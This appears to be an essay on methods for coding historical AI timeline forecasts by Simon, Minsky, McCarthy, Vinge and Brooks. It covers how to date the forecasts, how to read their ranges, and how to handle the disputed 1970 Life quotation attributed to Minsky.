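If the chess authorities had banned computers in 1965, Simon's forecast could not have been judged either, but it would have failed without the ban. The chess program he and Newell wrote in the 1950s had lost to a ten-year-old, "a pretty bright one" by his account (Stewart 1994, in *Herbert A. Simon*). It is therefore useful to record whether the milestone would have arrived if the condition had been met. The answer is unknown for Holm and no for Simon.

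Some conditions make it impossible for a forecast to fail. If a speaker expects AI by 2000 "unless the problem proves harder than we think", the absence of AI in 2000 is evidence that the exception applied. Such a phrase is better coded as doubt, under strength of belief, than as a condition. Simon's clause is much better because anyone can read the rules of a chess competition without knowing who won. A few forecasters, including the mathematician I. J. Good in 1959, also gave odds on the condition itself.

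### How late were they?

Simon was wrong about 1967 by every threshold below, but how wrong he was depends heavily on the threshold.

The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. Kasparov's title was not at stake, but Simon was forecasting how well computers would play, and a match win over the reigning champion is a fair test of that. In *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list thread from October 1997, one contributor argued that Deep Blue was tuned to Kasparov's style and would probably have been eliminated in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. By that standard no computer has ever become champion. But it seems perverse to require the official title, because it is still a contest between people and Simon's clause would therefore excuse the forecast permanently.

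The theorem prediction is harder to judge because "important", "new" and "discover" can each be read strictly or loosely. Simon's Logic Theorist, which he announced in January 1956, found proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, but Whitehead and Russell had already proved them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, using a computer to check a huge number of cases. The result was new and important, but they had designed the argument themselves.

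In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of searching. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic, and good logicians had failed to answer the question. The program found the proof by itself, so the theorem was certainly new. It was less clearly important, since the question mattered mainly to specialists. It is also doubtful that EQP "discovered" the theorem, because Robbins had supplied the statement and the program supplied only the proof.

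The 2026 result is much harder to dispute. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs of points in a plane lying exactly one unit apart could not grow faster than a certain rate. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The disproof is itself a theorem, because it proves that some arrangements have more such pairs than Erdős thought possible. A person had again posed the question, but the model reached the opposite of the answer he expected, which is closer to discovery than confirming his conjecture would have been.

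| Threshold | Year reached | Years after 1967 | Actual wait divided by ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computer checks the cases in a proof people designed | 1976 | 9 | 1.9 |
| A program proves an open conjecture by itself | 1996 | 29 | 3.9 |
| A computer beats the reigning chess champion in a match | 1997 | 30 | 4.0 |
| A model overturns a famous conjecture | 2026 | 59 | 6.9 |

The theorem forecast was 29 years late if "important" means only that experts had tried and failed to prove the theorem, and 59 years late if it means that mathematicians well outside the specialty would care about it. The plain wording seems to favour a date nearer the second, but the first, 1996, is defensible. A coder should choose the threshold for "important" before seeing the dates.

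Simon's own threshold must have been lower than either. Langlois (2002) reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that in 1994 Simon considered all his predictions fulfilled except the one about chess, which he said was off by only a factor of 4. That factor was accurate, since four times ten years from 1957 is 1997, and he named it three years before Deep Blue's win. But nobody had yet proved the Robbins conjecture in 1994, so he must have been counting something easier as an important new theorem. In a 1998 e-mail exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

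### "Any work that a man can do"

Muehlhauser, who read the 1960 sentence in context, isn't sure that it is a forecast of human-level AI for 1980, though it appears to be one. In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser reasons that if Simon expected people to still be operating such equipment in 1980, he may not have been talking about machines that match people in every area.

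The objection depends on what "comparative advantage" means. In economics, it concerns who is *relatively* better at a task. Langlois quotes Simon's illustration: if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, a firm will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. The computers are better at both jobs, but people keep the dictation because the machines are more useful elsewhere. So a forecast that people will retain a comparative advantage in some jobs is compatible with machines that can do all of them.

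Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what firms would pay for them to do. He began the sentence about "any work" with "Technologically" and the next one, about the jobs people would keep, with "Economically". In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", he also wrote that the technical capability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" was much less than twenty-five years away.

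Muehlhauser's doubt has support beyond the comparative-advantage passage, however. The phrase "in organizations" restricts the claim, and the essay also says that machines were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from replacing the brain. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) projected an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which is growth of about 3.5% a year. He added that the economic problems of that generation and the next would be problems of scarcity. These are odd expectations for someone who thought that machines would soon be able to do everything, unless he also thought that they would be expensive.

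On balance the plain reading is better, as long as the kind of ability is specified in the row. Simon forecast machines that could do any job at some price, but he did not say they would do every job more cheaply than a person, which was the standard in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. His remarks on comparative advantage imply that he expected people to remain cheaper for some work.

Another sentence from the 1960 essay might better suit a coder who defines human-level AI by cognitive ability. Simon wrote that duplicating the brain's problem-solving and information-handling was "not far off", and that he would be surprised if it took more than a decade. This is closer to the milestone than the famous quotation, and its predicted date is ten years earlier. The table omits maxIY, which is blank for all three statements.

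| Milestone in 1960 | Time phrase | Armstrong's single year | minPY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The brain's problem-solving and information-handling | "Within the next decade" | 1970 (end-date) or 1965 (midpoint) | 1970 |
| Any work a person can do | "Within twenty years" | 1980 (end-date) or 1970 (midpoint) | 1980 |
| Any human function in an organisation | "Much less than twenty-five years" | 1985 (end-date) or 1972 (midpoint) | 1985 |

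The minPY column cannot register "much less than", so the most emphatic of the three phrases gets the latest date.

Simon did not think machines had reached the wider milestone by its deadline. In *Computer Intelligence*, Staples (1983) reports that Simon told a business audience that it was much easier to automate a college professor than a bulldozer operator, and that people had somewhat exaggerated the rate of progress in robotics.

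### When the twenty years begin

The famous sentence appeared again in a book, Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*. The forecast is the same, but counting from the book, as the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions does, moves the due date from 1980 to 1985. The archive and *Philosophy of Computer Science*, a University at Buffalo course page, both date the chess forecast from the printed paper, which makes it due in 1968. Simon gave the talk in November 1957 and the journal printed it in its January–February 1958 issue, so recording only the years turns a gap of two or three months into a full year.

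Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection that dates the chess forecast to 1956 instead of 1957, which would make it due in 1966. Simon also told Rapaport that the paper was available in his collection *Models of Bounded Rationality*, published in 1982. A coder who used the collection's publication date would record Simon as predicting a computer chess champion by 1992.

An error of a year or two in dating Simon's chess forecast hardly matters, but five years can matter for his "any work" forecast. By Muehlhauser's count, only five of the 65 individual forecasts in AI Impacts' collection are by the earliest AI scientists, so a five-year error in one of them moves that group's average by a year.

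Duplicate entries are worse. If one source dates the sentence to 1960 and another to 1965, and the dataset includes both, Simon appears to have expected the milestone in 1980 and then, five years later, in 1985. He would seem to have kept predicting that AI was twenty years away, which is the habit researchers want to test for.

It is safer to date a statement from its first appearance than from a reprint. An author who reprints a forecast is arguably making it again, but the reprint is weak evidence that he meant the forecast period to start again, because he may not have reread the sentence. A reprint should get its own row only if the author clearly restates the forecast from the later date.

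## Minsky, 1961 to 1970: "within a generation" and a disputed quotation

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, appears in many collections of failed AI forecasts. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime, and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. Only the Life quotation gives a timeframe in years, so a coder has to decide how long a lifetime or a generation lasts to date the other two.

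### Whose lifetime?

Muehlhauser quotes Minsky's 1961 forecast as "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." Minsky was 33. If "our lifetime" means his own, the coder needs an age at death. When Kaj Sotala checked whether forecasters in the main dataset put AI inside their own lifetimes, he assumed that everyone lives to 80, as *AI timeline predictions* explains. That gives 2007 for Minsky. Eighty is a little generous for 1961, when an American man of his age could expect to reach his low seventies. Minsky died in 2016, at 88.

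But Minsky said "our", which could include his audience. A student who heard him at 20 and lived to 80 would have died in 2021.

| Whose lifetime | End-date reading | Midpoint reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minsky's, if he expected to reach 72 | 1999 | 1980 |
| Minsky's, if everyone lives to 80 | 2007 | 1984 |
| Minsky's, as it turned out | 2016 | 1988 |
| A 20-year-old listener's, to age 80 | 2021 | 1991 |
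| A baby's, born in 1961, to age 80 | 2041 | 2001 |

The actual date of death is the hardest choice to defend, even though it looks the most factual. Two people of the same age who spoke the same sentence on the same day would get different forecasts if one of them fell ill, and nobody could fill in the row while the speaker was alive. The speaker could at least have known his life expectancy. There is less basis for choosing between the speaker's lifetime and the audience's, and I would default to the speaker's only because his age is on record and his listeners' ages are not.

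The choice also affects a test for the "Maes-Garreau law", the supposed habit of predicting AI for the end of one's own life. Armstrong and Sotala subtracted each forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted date, so a result of zero fit the law perfectly. If a coder turns "within our lifetime" into the year of the speaker's expected death, the result is always zero, even if the speaker expected AI decades earlier. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they tested fell within five years of zero, so a few rows coded this way could noticeably inflate the count.

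### Does "may" make a forecast?

All the dates in the table depend on the assumption that Minsky expected machines to surpass people in the period, but he said only that they "may". Taken literally, this means only that the probability is above zero, and AI Impacts' scheme would leave both minPY and maxIY blank.

The end-date reading usually gives a date that is too late, but with "may" it can give one that is too early, because the median date could fall well after the period ends. Suppose again that a speaker gives AI the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes, and that "our lifetime" ends in 2007. If by "may" Minsky meant a 20% chance, his median date was around 2104. At 40% it was about 2023, and at 90% about 1975.

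Some evidence suggests that he chose such words with care. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky said that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. He prefaced this with "Although I doubt it, it still remains possible to me", so he could call something possible while thinking it unlikely. He also offered to bet that the 704 could "eventually" read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Labs, liked the bets but wanted to know how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

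On the other hand, just before the sentence about our lifetime, Minsky called himself "very optimistic about the eventual outcome", and just after it he said he believed that Simon and his colleagues shared his view. A year earlier, Simon had written that machines *would* be capable of any work a person can do within twenty years. If Minsky had that forecast in mind, his "may" was probably modesty. But this is weak evidence for a date, because it infers the strength of Minsky's belief from Simon's sentence. The row is worth keeping, with "may" in the strength field and no forecast year.

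### How long is a generation?

The 1967 forecast has no such hedge. Minsky (1967) wrote in *Computation*, a textbook on the theory of computing machines, that he was "convinced". The forecast is hard to date because "within a generation" doesn't specify a fixed number of years. In demography, a generation is roughly the average age of parents when their children are born, which varies between populations and is usually higher for fathers than for mothers. In ordinary speech, people use the word for anything from 20 to about 33 years.

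| Assumed length of a generation | End-date reading | Midpoint reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 1987 | 1977 |
| 25 years | 1992 | 1979 |
| 30 years | 1997 | 1982 |
| 33 years | 2000 | 1983 |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions enters 1997 for Minsky's "within a generation", on the grounds that "a generation is commonly read as thirty years". The archive states its rule, which many lists don't, but cites no source for it. Armstrong's procedure accepts only a date the speaker named or the midpoint of a range. Minsky gave neither, so the coder has to supply a number before applying the procedure.

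The number chosen affects whether Minsky's forecast fits the suspicion that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. On the end-date reading, the forecast falls in that window if a generation lasts 20 or 25 years, but not if it lasts 30 or 33. On the midpoint reading, those four waits shrink to 10, 12, 15 and 16 years, so only the last two fall in the window. A coder could therefore make this row support the suspicion or count against it without breaking any published rule.

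"Generation" could also refer to computers or computer experts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used it for both in one sentence in 1961, when he asked whether the next generation of experts could produce "a real mutation for the next generation of computers". Generations of computers in those years were much shorter than human ones. Minsky was writing about a technological revolution and gave no sign of meaning generations of hardware, so the human meaning is far more natural. A coder who found the phrase in a paper on computer design would still have to check which meaning was intended.

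The minPY column records only what a statement implies, which suggests a way to choose among the four lengths. If Minsky might have meant any length in the table, his sentence implies that AI is more likely than not by 2000, but not by 1987, because he might have been thinking of 30 years. A cautious coder would enter 2000 and keep "within a generation" in the time-phrase field, where a reader can see that the year is not Minsky's. That date is probably later than he intended, and the AI Impacts measure already tends toward late dates.

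### "Substantially solved"

The archive's version of the quotation omits the words between "Within a generation" and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". There, Minsky wrote that he was convinced "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The omission removes both his statement of confidence and the closest he came to defining the milestone.

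The definition is weaker than it sounds. "Few" allows exceptions, and Minsky didn't list them. If machines could do everything except understand stories and learn from experience, only two compartments would remain outside, but both are very large. He also didn't explain what puts a compartment inside the machine's realm. Just before the forecast, he listed what machines could already do in 1967, including playing games, learning to play them, handling abstract mathematical problems and dealing with ordinary-language expressions, and he called these "the beginnings". If a compartment counts as soon as a machine does something useful in it, he was predicting that machines would be useful in most areas of thought, though they might still be much worse than people in most of them. If the machine has to match a person, he was predicting something close to human-level AI.

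The problem could also be "solved" before anyone built the machine. A researcher who knew in 1995 how to make a thinking machine, but lacked a computer fast enough to run it, could reasonably say that the problem was substantially solved.

The archive is still right to mark the forecast as wrong, because nobody in 1997 or 2000 had a general method for making machines that think. The wording matters more for judging how far off the date was. The archive adds that the problem "is not solved today", but people could disagree in good faith about how many compartments remain, since a model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős in May 2026. "Human-level AI" is a fair milestone label for the row as long as the original phrase stays beside it.

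Minsky later told a story that fits badly with the forecast. In 2011, in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalled Kubrick asking him, during preparations for the film, whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He remembered answering that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. The film came out in 1968, so the conversation dates from about the same time as the textbook. Understanding language is a major compartment of intellect, and 2001 is later than every date in the table. But the printed sentence of 1967 is much better evidence of what Minsky was willing to predict, because he was recalling the exchange more than forty years later and added that his answer had turned out to be true.

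### The quotation in Life

The statement that looks easiest to code is in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The journalist Brad Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months it would reach genius level, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

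The quotation has a named speaker, a detailed milestone and a numerical range, which is 1973 to 1978 when counted from 1970. Armstrong's rules give 1975, and AI Impacts' scheme gives a maxIY of 1973 and a minPY of 1978. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions records the date as 1978, credits Minsky and cites an interview in Life, with no warning that the quotation is disputed.

Minsky rejected the quotation, according to two histories of AI and an interview that Muehlhauser collected. Daniel Crevier wrote in his 1993 history that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck described "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him" in hers. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and recalled having held a far vaguer view at the time, which he credited to his colleague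 John McCarthy. Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1981 in which Minsky endorsed that view.

Minsky's denial is more credible because he made it in 1970, before the prediction had failed. People tend to misremember their predictions to their own advantage after they fail. He may have had other reasons to disown it, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues. According to Darrach, several of them thought the timetable "somewhat wishful" and wanted 15 years.

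McCorduck also quotes Bert Raphael, one of the three scientists who led the robot project. Raphael said that Darrach wrote as if he had watched the robot go down the hall from office to office, but that the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach's article opens with the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour and looking in at each open door. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or "completely out of context".

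Muehlhauser lists further errors. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot, with the right devices and programming, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, whereas Crevier wrote that it could barely negotiate straight corridors. A reporter can get a name wrong and still quote people accurately, but inventing a demonstration would be more damaging, because a writer who would do that might also invent a quotation. However, Raphael was hardly a neutral witness, and he worked in California while Minsky was at MIT, so he could not have known what Minsky told Darrach.

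Minsky's laboratory was less confident in writing. The *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a request to the Pentagon's research agency, conceded that where a task required understanding of things like space, time and people's desires, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". Applicants for funding have reason to make their work sound advanced, so the admission carries some weight. Darrach's own article contains a similar admission. It describes Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert starting a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and quotes Papert as saying it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary didn't have her little lamb for lunch. Getting from nursery rhymes to Shakespeare in three years is a lot to expect, even for someone who thought little of existing programs but expected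 very fast progress.

Minsky's 1967 forecast of AI "within a generation" doesn't contradict the "three to eight years" that Darrach reported. If Minsky was 90% sure of AI within 30 years, and gave it the same chance of arriving each year if it hadn't already, his median date was 1976, which is inside Darrach's range. However, someone with that median would probably not choose the word "generation".

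The best evidence would be Minsky's rebuttal, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. If Minsky wrote that he had never given a date, there is no forecast to record. If he wrote that Darrach had dropped a condition, or had changed "possible" to "will", there is a 1970 forecast to record, but with different wording. On present evidence, it is more likely than not that Minsky never said the sentence as printed, though he quite possibly said something like it.

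### Exclude, flag or credit to Darrach

A coder could reasonably exclude the row, which keeps a doubtful quotation out of every average. The coder could also keep the row and add a field that marks the attribution as disputed, so that researchers can run their analysis with and without it. A third reasonable option is to name Darrach as the speaker, since he certainly published the words.

This matters a lot in a small set. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has four forecasts from before 1971 of machines with at least human ability. The archive's dates put those machines 20 years away for Simon, 35 for I. J. Good, 30 for Minsky in 1967 and 8 for the Life quotation.

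| Treatment of the Life quotation | Average wait | Median wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it under Minsky's name | 23 years | 25 years |
| Exclude it | 28 years | 30 years |
| Credit it to Darrach | 28 years for the experts, 8 for Darrach | 30 years for the experts, 8 for Darrach |

With a flag, the researcher can report both of the first two lines. The disputed quotation is the only one of the four with a wait under 20 years, so the impression that the founders expected AI almost at once depends heavily on it.

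The main dataset is larger, but it has few early rows. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted only eleven predictions from before 1980 in the original version, apart from a 1972 survey and an accidental duplicate of it, so one row is about 9% of that group. In the revised version, AI Impacts found that six very early predictions all had waits below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. If one of the six were a disputed quotation, removing it would raise that figure to 3.1%, and the early optimism would still stand out. Removing two such rows would raise it to 6.3%, and the case for early optimism would look much weaker.

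Crediting Darrach is the least satisfactory option. It moves the row from the experts to the non-experts and attributes to Darrach an opinion he didn't express. He wrote that he had to smile at his "instant credulity", as if a clever piece of science fiction had taken him in. The forecast he made in his own voice was that a chess program would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. His name belongs in the source field. Armstrong and Sotala cite "Darrach 1970" for the claim that AI was just around the corner, which correctly identifies the article but not who made the prediction.

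Flagging the disputed quotation is the best choice, provided the flag is in the same row. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), which lists one failed forecast per person, notes below the table that Minsky disputed the magazine quotation. Keenable also published a version that counts every statement and has two rows for Minsky, but its notes no longer mention the dispute.

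Rules for removing repeated forecasts can make the problem worse. AI Impacts dropped predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart. Minsky's three statements span nine years, so at most one can stay, and the published rule doesn't specify which. If the 1970 statement stays, the sentence he denied becomes his only forecast. In one of his checks, Sotala kept each person's earliest prediction. That would leave Minsky's 1961 statement, which gives no date for what it predicts and is qualified with "may".

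Muehlhauser's warning that much of the main dataset was assembled without access to primary sources applies especially to famous quotations like these, because people copy them from one another and introduce small changes. His own transcription says the machine will be "able to educate itself", where Life printed that it would "begin to educate itself". That slip is harmless, unlike the archive's cut to the 1967 sentence, and checking the originals corrects both. Checking Life, however, would only confirm that the magazine printed the three-to-eight-year forecast under Minsky's name. When a reporter attributes words to someone, the coder also has to find out whether that person accepted them. Armstrong and colleagues advise ignoring later clarifications, but this doesn't rule out considering a denial, which concerns whether there was a prediction at all.

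## McCarthy in 1977 and Vinge in 1993: turning a range into a year

In 1977 John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, said that AI would take "five to 500 years". In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Armstrong's rules replace a range with its midpoint, which gives 2229 for McCarthy and 2017 for Vinge. 2017 is a fair summary of what Vinge wrote, but it is hard to believe that McCarthy meant 2229.

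### Is "five to 500 years" a forecast?

Muehlhauser traced McCarthy's remark through the press. In the 1977 article, McCarthy said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A 1978 article gave the same range of five to 500 years for domestic robots, which is a different milestone. By 1981 Minsky was saying that McCarthy had told a reporter "four to 400 years", and Minsky repeated those figures in the interview where he called the Life quotation made up.

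McCarthy used the range before the 1977 article, in notes for the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project (1972) that he wrote to justify continued funding from the Pentagon's research agency. He was still using it in a later set of slides (McCarthy, 2004): "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

There is a good case that McCarthy was declining to forecast. In the 1972 notes he wrote that nobody could give a definite answer yet, because researchers hadn't fully identified the main problems, and he called the range a "vague estimate". He also never adjusted it. If he had seriously expected AI between 1977 and 2472, he should have said in 2004 that it would take at most 468 years, but he started again from 500.

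Still, by giving the range, McCarthy claimed that AI would take at least five years and that it would come eventually. He sincerely believed the second claim, and answered in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* that human-level AI would be achieved (McCarthy, 2005). That is enough to meet Armstrong and Sotala's loose definition of a prediction.

The 1972 notes also explain why the range is wide. McCarthy thought AI required at least one "major stroke of genius", after which it might take only a few years, but he thought it might instead require many successive discoveries. If a stroke of genius is equally likely in any year, the expected wait stays the same however long people have already waited, so a forecaster can sincerely repeat the same range for decades.

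### Two ways to find the middle

The midpoint rule uses the arithmetic mean of 5 and 500 years, which is 252.5 years and gives 2229 after rounding down. The geometric mean is the square root of 5 × 500, or 50 years, which gives 2027.

The arithmetic mean suits a speaker who thinks in years, as in "25 years, give or take five", while the geometric mean suits one who thinks in multiples, as I. J. Good did in 1959 when he gave 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". The choice hardly matters for a narrow range, since "20 to 30 years" has an arithmetic mean of 25 and a geometric mean of 24.5. But McCarthy's upper end is a hundred times his lower one, so his range reads naturally as 50 years, give or take a factor of ten.

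Each mean implies a different belief if the coder treats it as the median date. If McCarthy thought every year from 1982 to 2477 equally likely, his median was 2229 and he gave AI less than a 4% chance of arriving by 2000. If he thought every doubling of the wait equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years had the same probability as 250 to 500, his median was 2027 and the chance by 2000 was 33%. In the stroke-of-genius story, AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. His median was then about 2079 if he thought AI as likely to arrive before 1982 as after 2477.

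A later statement by McCarthy helps to choose between them. At a 2006 conference, when participants discussed what AI would be like in 50 years, he called human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056. His median was therefore at most 50 years away, whereas the arithmetic midpoint of his usual range would have been 2258. This is good evidence against the arithmetic mean, unless he had become far more optimistic since 1977. It is weaker evidence for the geometric mean, because the 50-year horizon came from the discussion topic.

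The geometric mean can also give a date that is too late. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, starting from an Air Force study group's estimate, allowed 15 years in which people and computers would think in partnership before machines could do much thinking alone. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The arithmetic mean of that range is 255 years and the geometric mean is 71, both far above his figure of 15.

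A coder who uses the geometric mean has to apply it to the waits. Applying it to the calendar years 1982 and 2477 gives 2215, which depends on where the calendar starts. The geometric mean is also useless for "within thirty years", because the lower end of that range is zero, which makes the mean zero too. Armstrong's rules exclude the geometric mean because the only average they allow is the midpoint.

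The table applies both means to the versions of McCarthy's remark that concern AI in general.

| Statement | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1972: "between five years and five hundred years" | 2224 | 2022 |
| 1977: "five to 500 years" | 2229 | 2027 |
| 1981: "four to 400 years", quoted by Minsky | 2183 | 2021 |
| 2004: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." | 2256 | 2054 |

Minsky's version may well be the 1977 remark, slightly misremembered. If so, his error changes the arithmetic result by 46 years and the geometric result by six.

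### How one row can dominate an average

The main dataset doesn't include McCarthy's range. Muehlhauser found that it contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. If the average wait in those three forecasts were 30 years, adding McCarthy's at 252.5 years would raise the average to about 86 years, and a researcher might conclude that experts in that period had become deeply pessimistic. Adding it at 50 years would raise the average to only 35 years.

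A larger sample reduces the problem but does not remove it. AI Impacts calculated a mean date of 2046 and a median of 2030 for its 65 rows, and warned that extreme outliers strongly influence the means. Adding a 66th row at 2229 would move the mean almost three years later. It would move the median at most halfway to the next date in the list, and a row at 2500 would move the median no further.

For McCarthy, it is probably best to leave the single-year column blank and record 5 and 500 as the ends of the range. He said in 1972 that he could not give a definite answer, so a coder who enters 2027 or 2229 attributes to him a precise forecast that he did not make.

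### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium. In the abstract he wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." In the body of the essay he expected superhuman intelligence to be created within the same thirty years, which is a slightly stronger claim, though he also argued that if it can happen, it will.

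Vinge then mentioned the writer Charles Platt's objection that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid "a relative-time ambiguity", he added that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. The essay therefore contains two codable time phrases for nearly the same event.

| Phrase | Armstrong's single year | minPY | maxIY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
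| "Within thirty years" | 2023 (end-date) or 2008 (midpoint) | 2023 | none |
| Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | 2017 | 2030 | 2005 |

The second phrase is the better one to code because Vinge wrote it to clarify the first. A coder who read only the abstract and used the end-date reading would have dated the forecast to 2023, seven years before the end of Vinge's range. That range ran from 12 to 37 years ahead, and its geometric mean is 21 years, or 2014. The arithmetic midpoint is only three years later, because the upper end of the range is about three times the lower end, compared with a hundred times in McCarthy's.

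Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI. If amplification had succeeded in 2020, his forecast would have come true without any human-level AI, so it doesn't make 2030 the latest date for the milestone in the main dataset.

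*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay in an anthology with the words "during the next 30 years" unchanged. A coder who counted from the book's date would get 2043, whereas the years 2005 and 2030 don't depend on the publication date. The reprint also includes a note from 2003 in which Vinge called the range still reasonable. The note clearly restates the forecast, so it should have its own row, dated 2003, with the same two years.

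### What "surprised" means as a probability

"Surprised" implies a low probability but doesn't specify how low. People attach very different numbers to such words, as they do to "likely". In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked them afterwards what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

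Vinge might have meant that the event had a 10% chance of coming before 2005 and a 10% chance of coming after 2030, in which case he thought it 80% likely to come between those years. If he meant 2.5% for each, he thought it 95% likely. The table shows what else he would have believed in each case, assuming his probabilities followed a bell curve.

| | 80% interval | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
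| Chance before 2005 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Chance after 2030 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Median date | 2017 | 2017 |
| Middle half of the probability | 2011 to 2024 | 2013 to 2022 |
| Chance after 2040 | 1% | 0.02% |

The median is the same in both columns, so a dataset with one year per row can't distinguish the two beliefs. The difference matters when judging whether forecasters are overconfident. Out of 40 forecasts like Vinge's, about eight should miss if the ranges are 80% intervals, and about two if they are 95% intervals. Five misses would suggest slight underconfidence in the first case and overconfidence in the second.

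Vinge may also not have considered the two surprises equally unlikely. He wrote that "maybe it won't happen at all", which adds probability to the late side. If he gave 5% to an arrival before 2005 and 20% to an arrival after 2030 or no arrival at all, his median on the same curve would be about 2021.

If a row records 2005, 2030 and the word "surprised", a researcher can try each of these readings and analyse the interval directly. The AI Impacts columns record both years, but only as limits on the median date. Vinge therefore gets the same entries as someone who thought the median lay between 2005 and 2030 but would not have been surprised by 2040.

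### Brooks: forecasts written to be coded

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review it every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains the three labels he used:

- NET ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before the year given.
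- BY means that it will happen by that year.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050.

Most of Brooks's entries need no interpretation, because a NET ("no earlier than") date is a lower limit and a BY date is an upper limit. NIML ("not in my lifetime") also has a fixed date, the start of 2050, which Brooks chose because it falls just after his 95th birthday. The coder therefore doesn't have to guess a year, as Minsky's "our lifetime" requires.

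| Prediction | Brooks's entry | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | 2023 | 2027 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | 2048 | none |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | 2050 | none |
| Wide deployment of a conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | unclear | unclear |

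The last entry has a year but no label. Brooks said in 2026 that he had been "too optimistic" about it, so he presumably meant 2025 as an expected date or a deadline.

He also split some milestones into stages. He gave three dates for a robot that can get around almost any American home: NET 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, NET 2030 for an expensive product and NET 2035 for an affordable one. Minsky's "substantially solved" doesn't specify a stage, so the coder has to guess which one would count.

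Even with this format, a milestone's meaning can change. Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis, operating with no human help, would be in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he decided to count services whose remote staff can intervene. He still marked the prediction correct, because Waymo, the market leader, had served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026. The change was fair, since an easier milestone can only arrive sooner, which makes a "no earlier than" forecast easier to refute. A dataset should still record both definitions.

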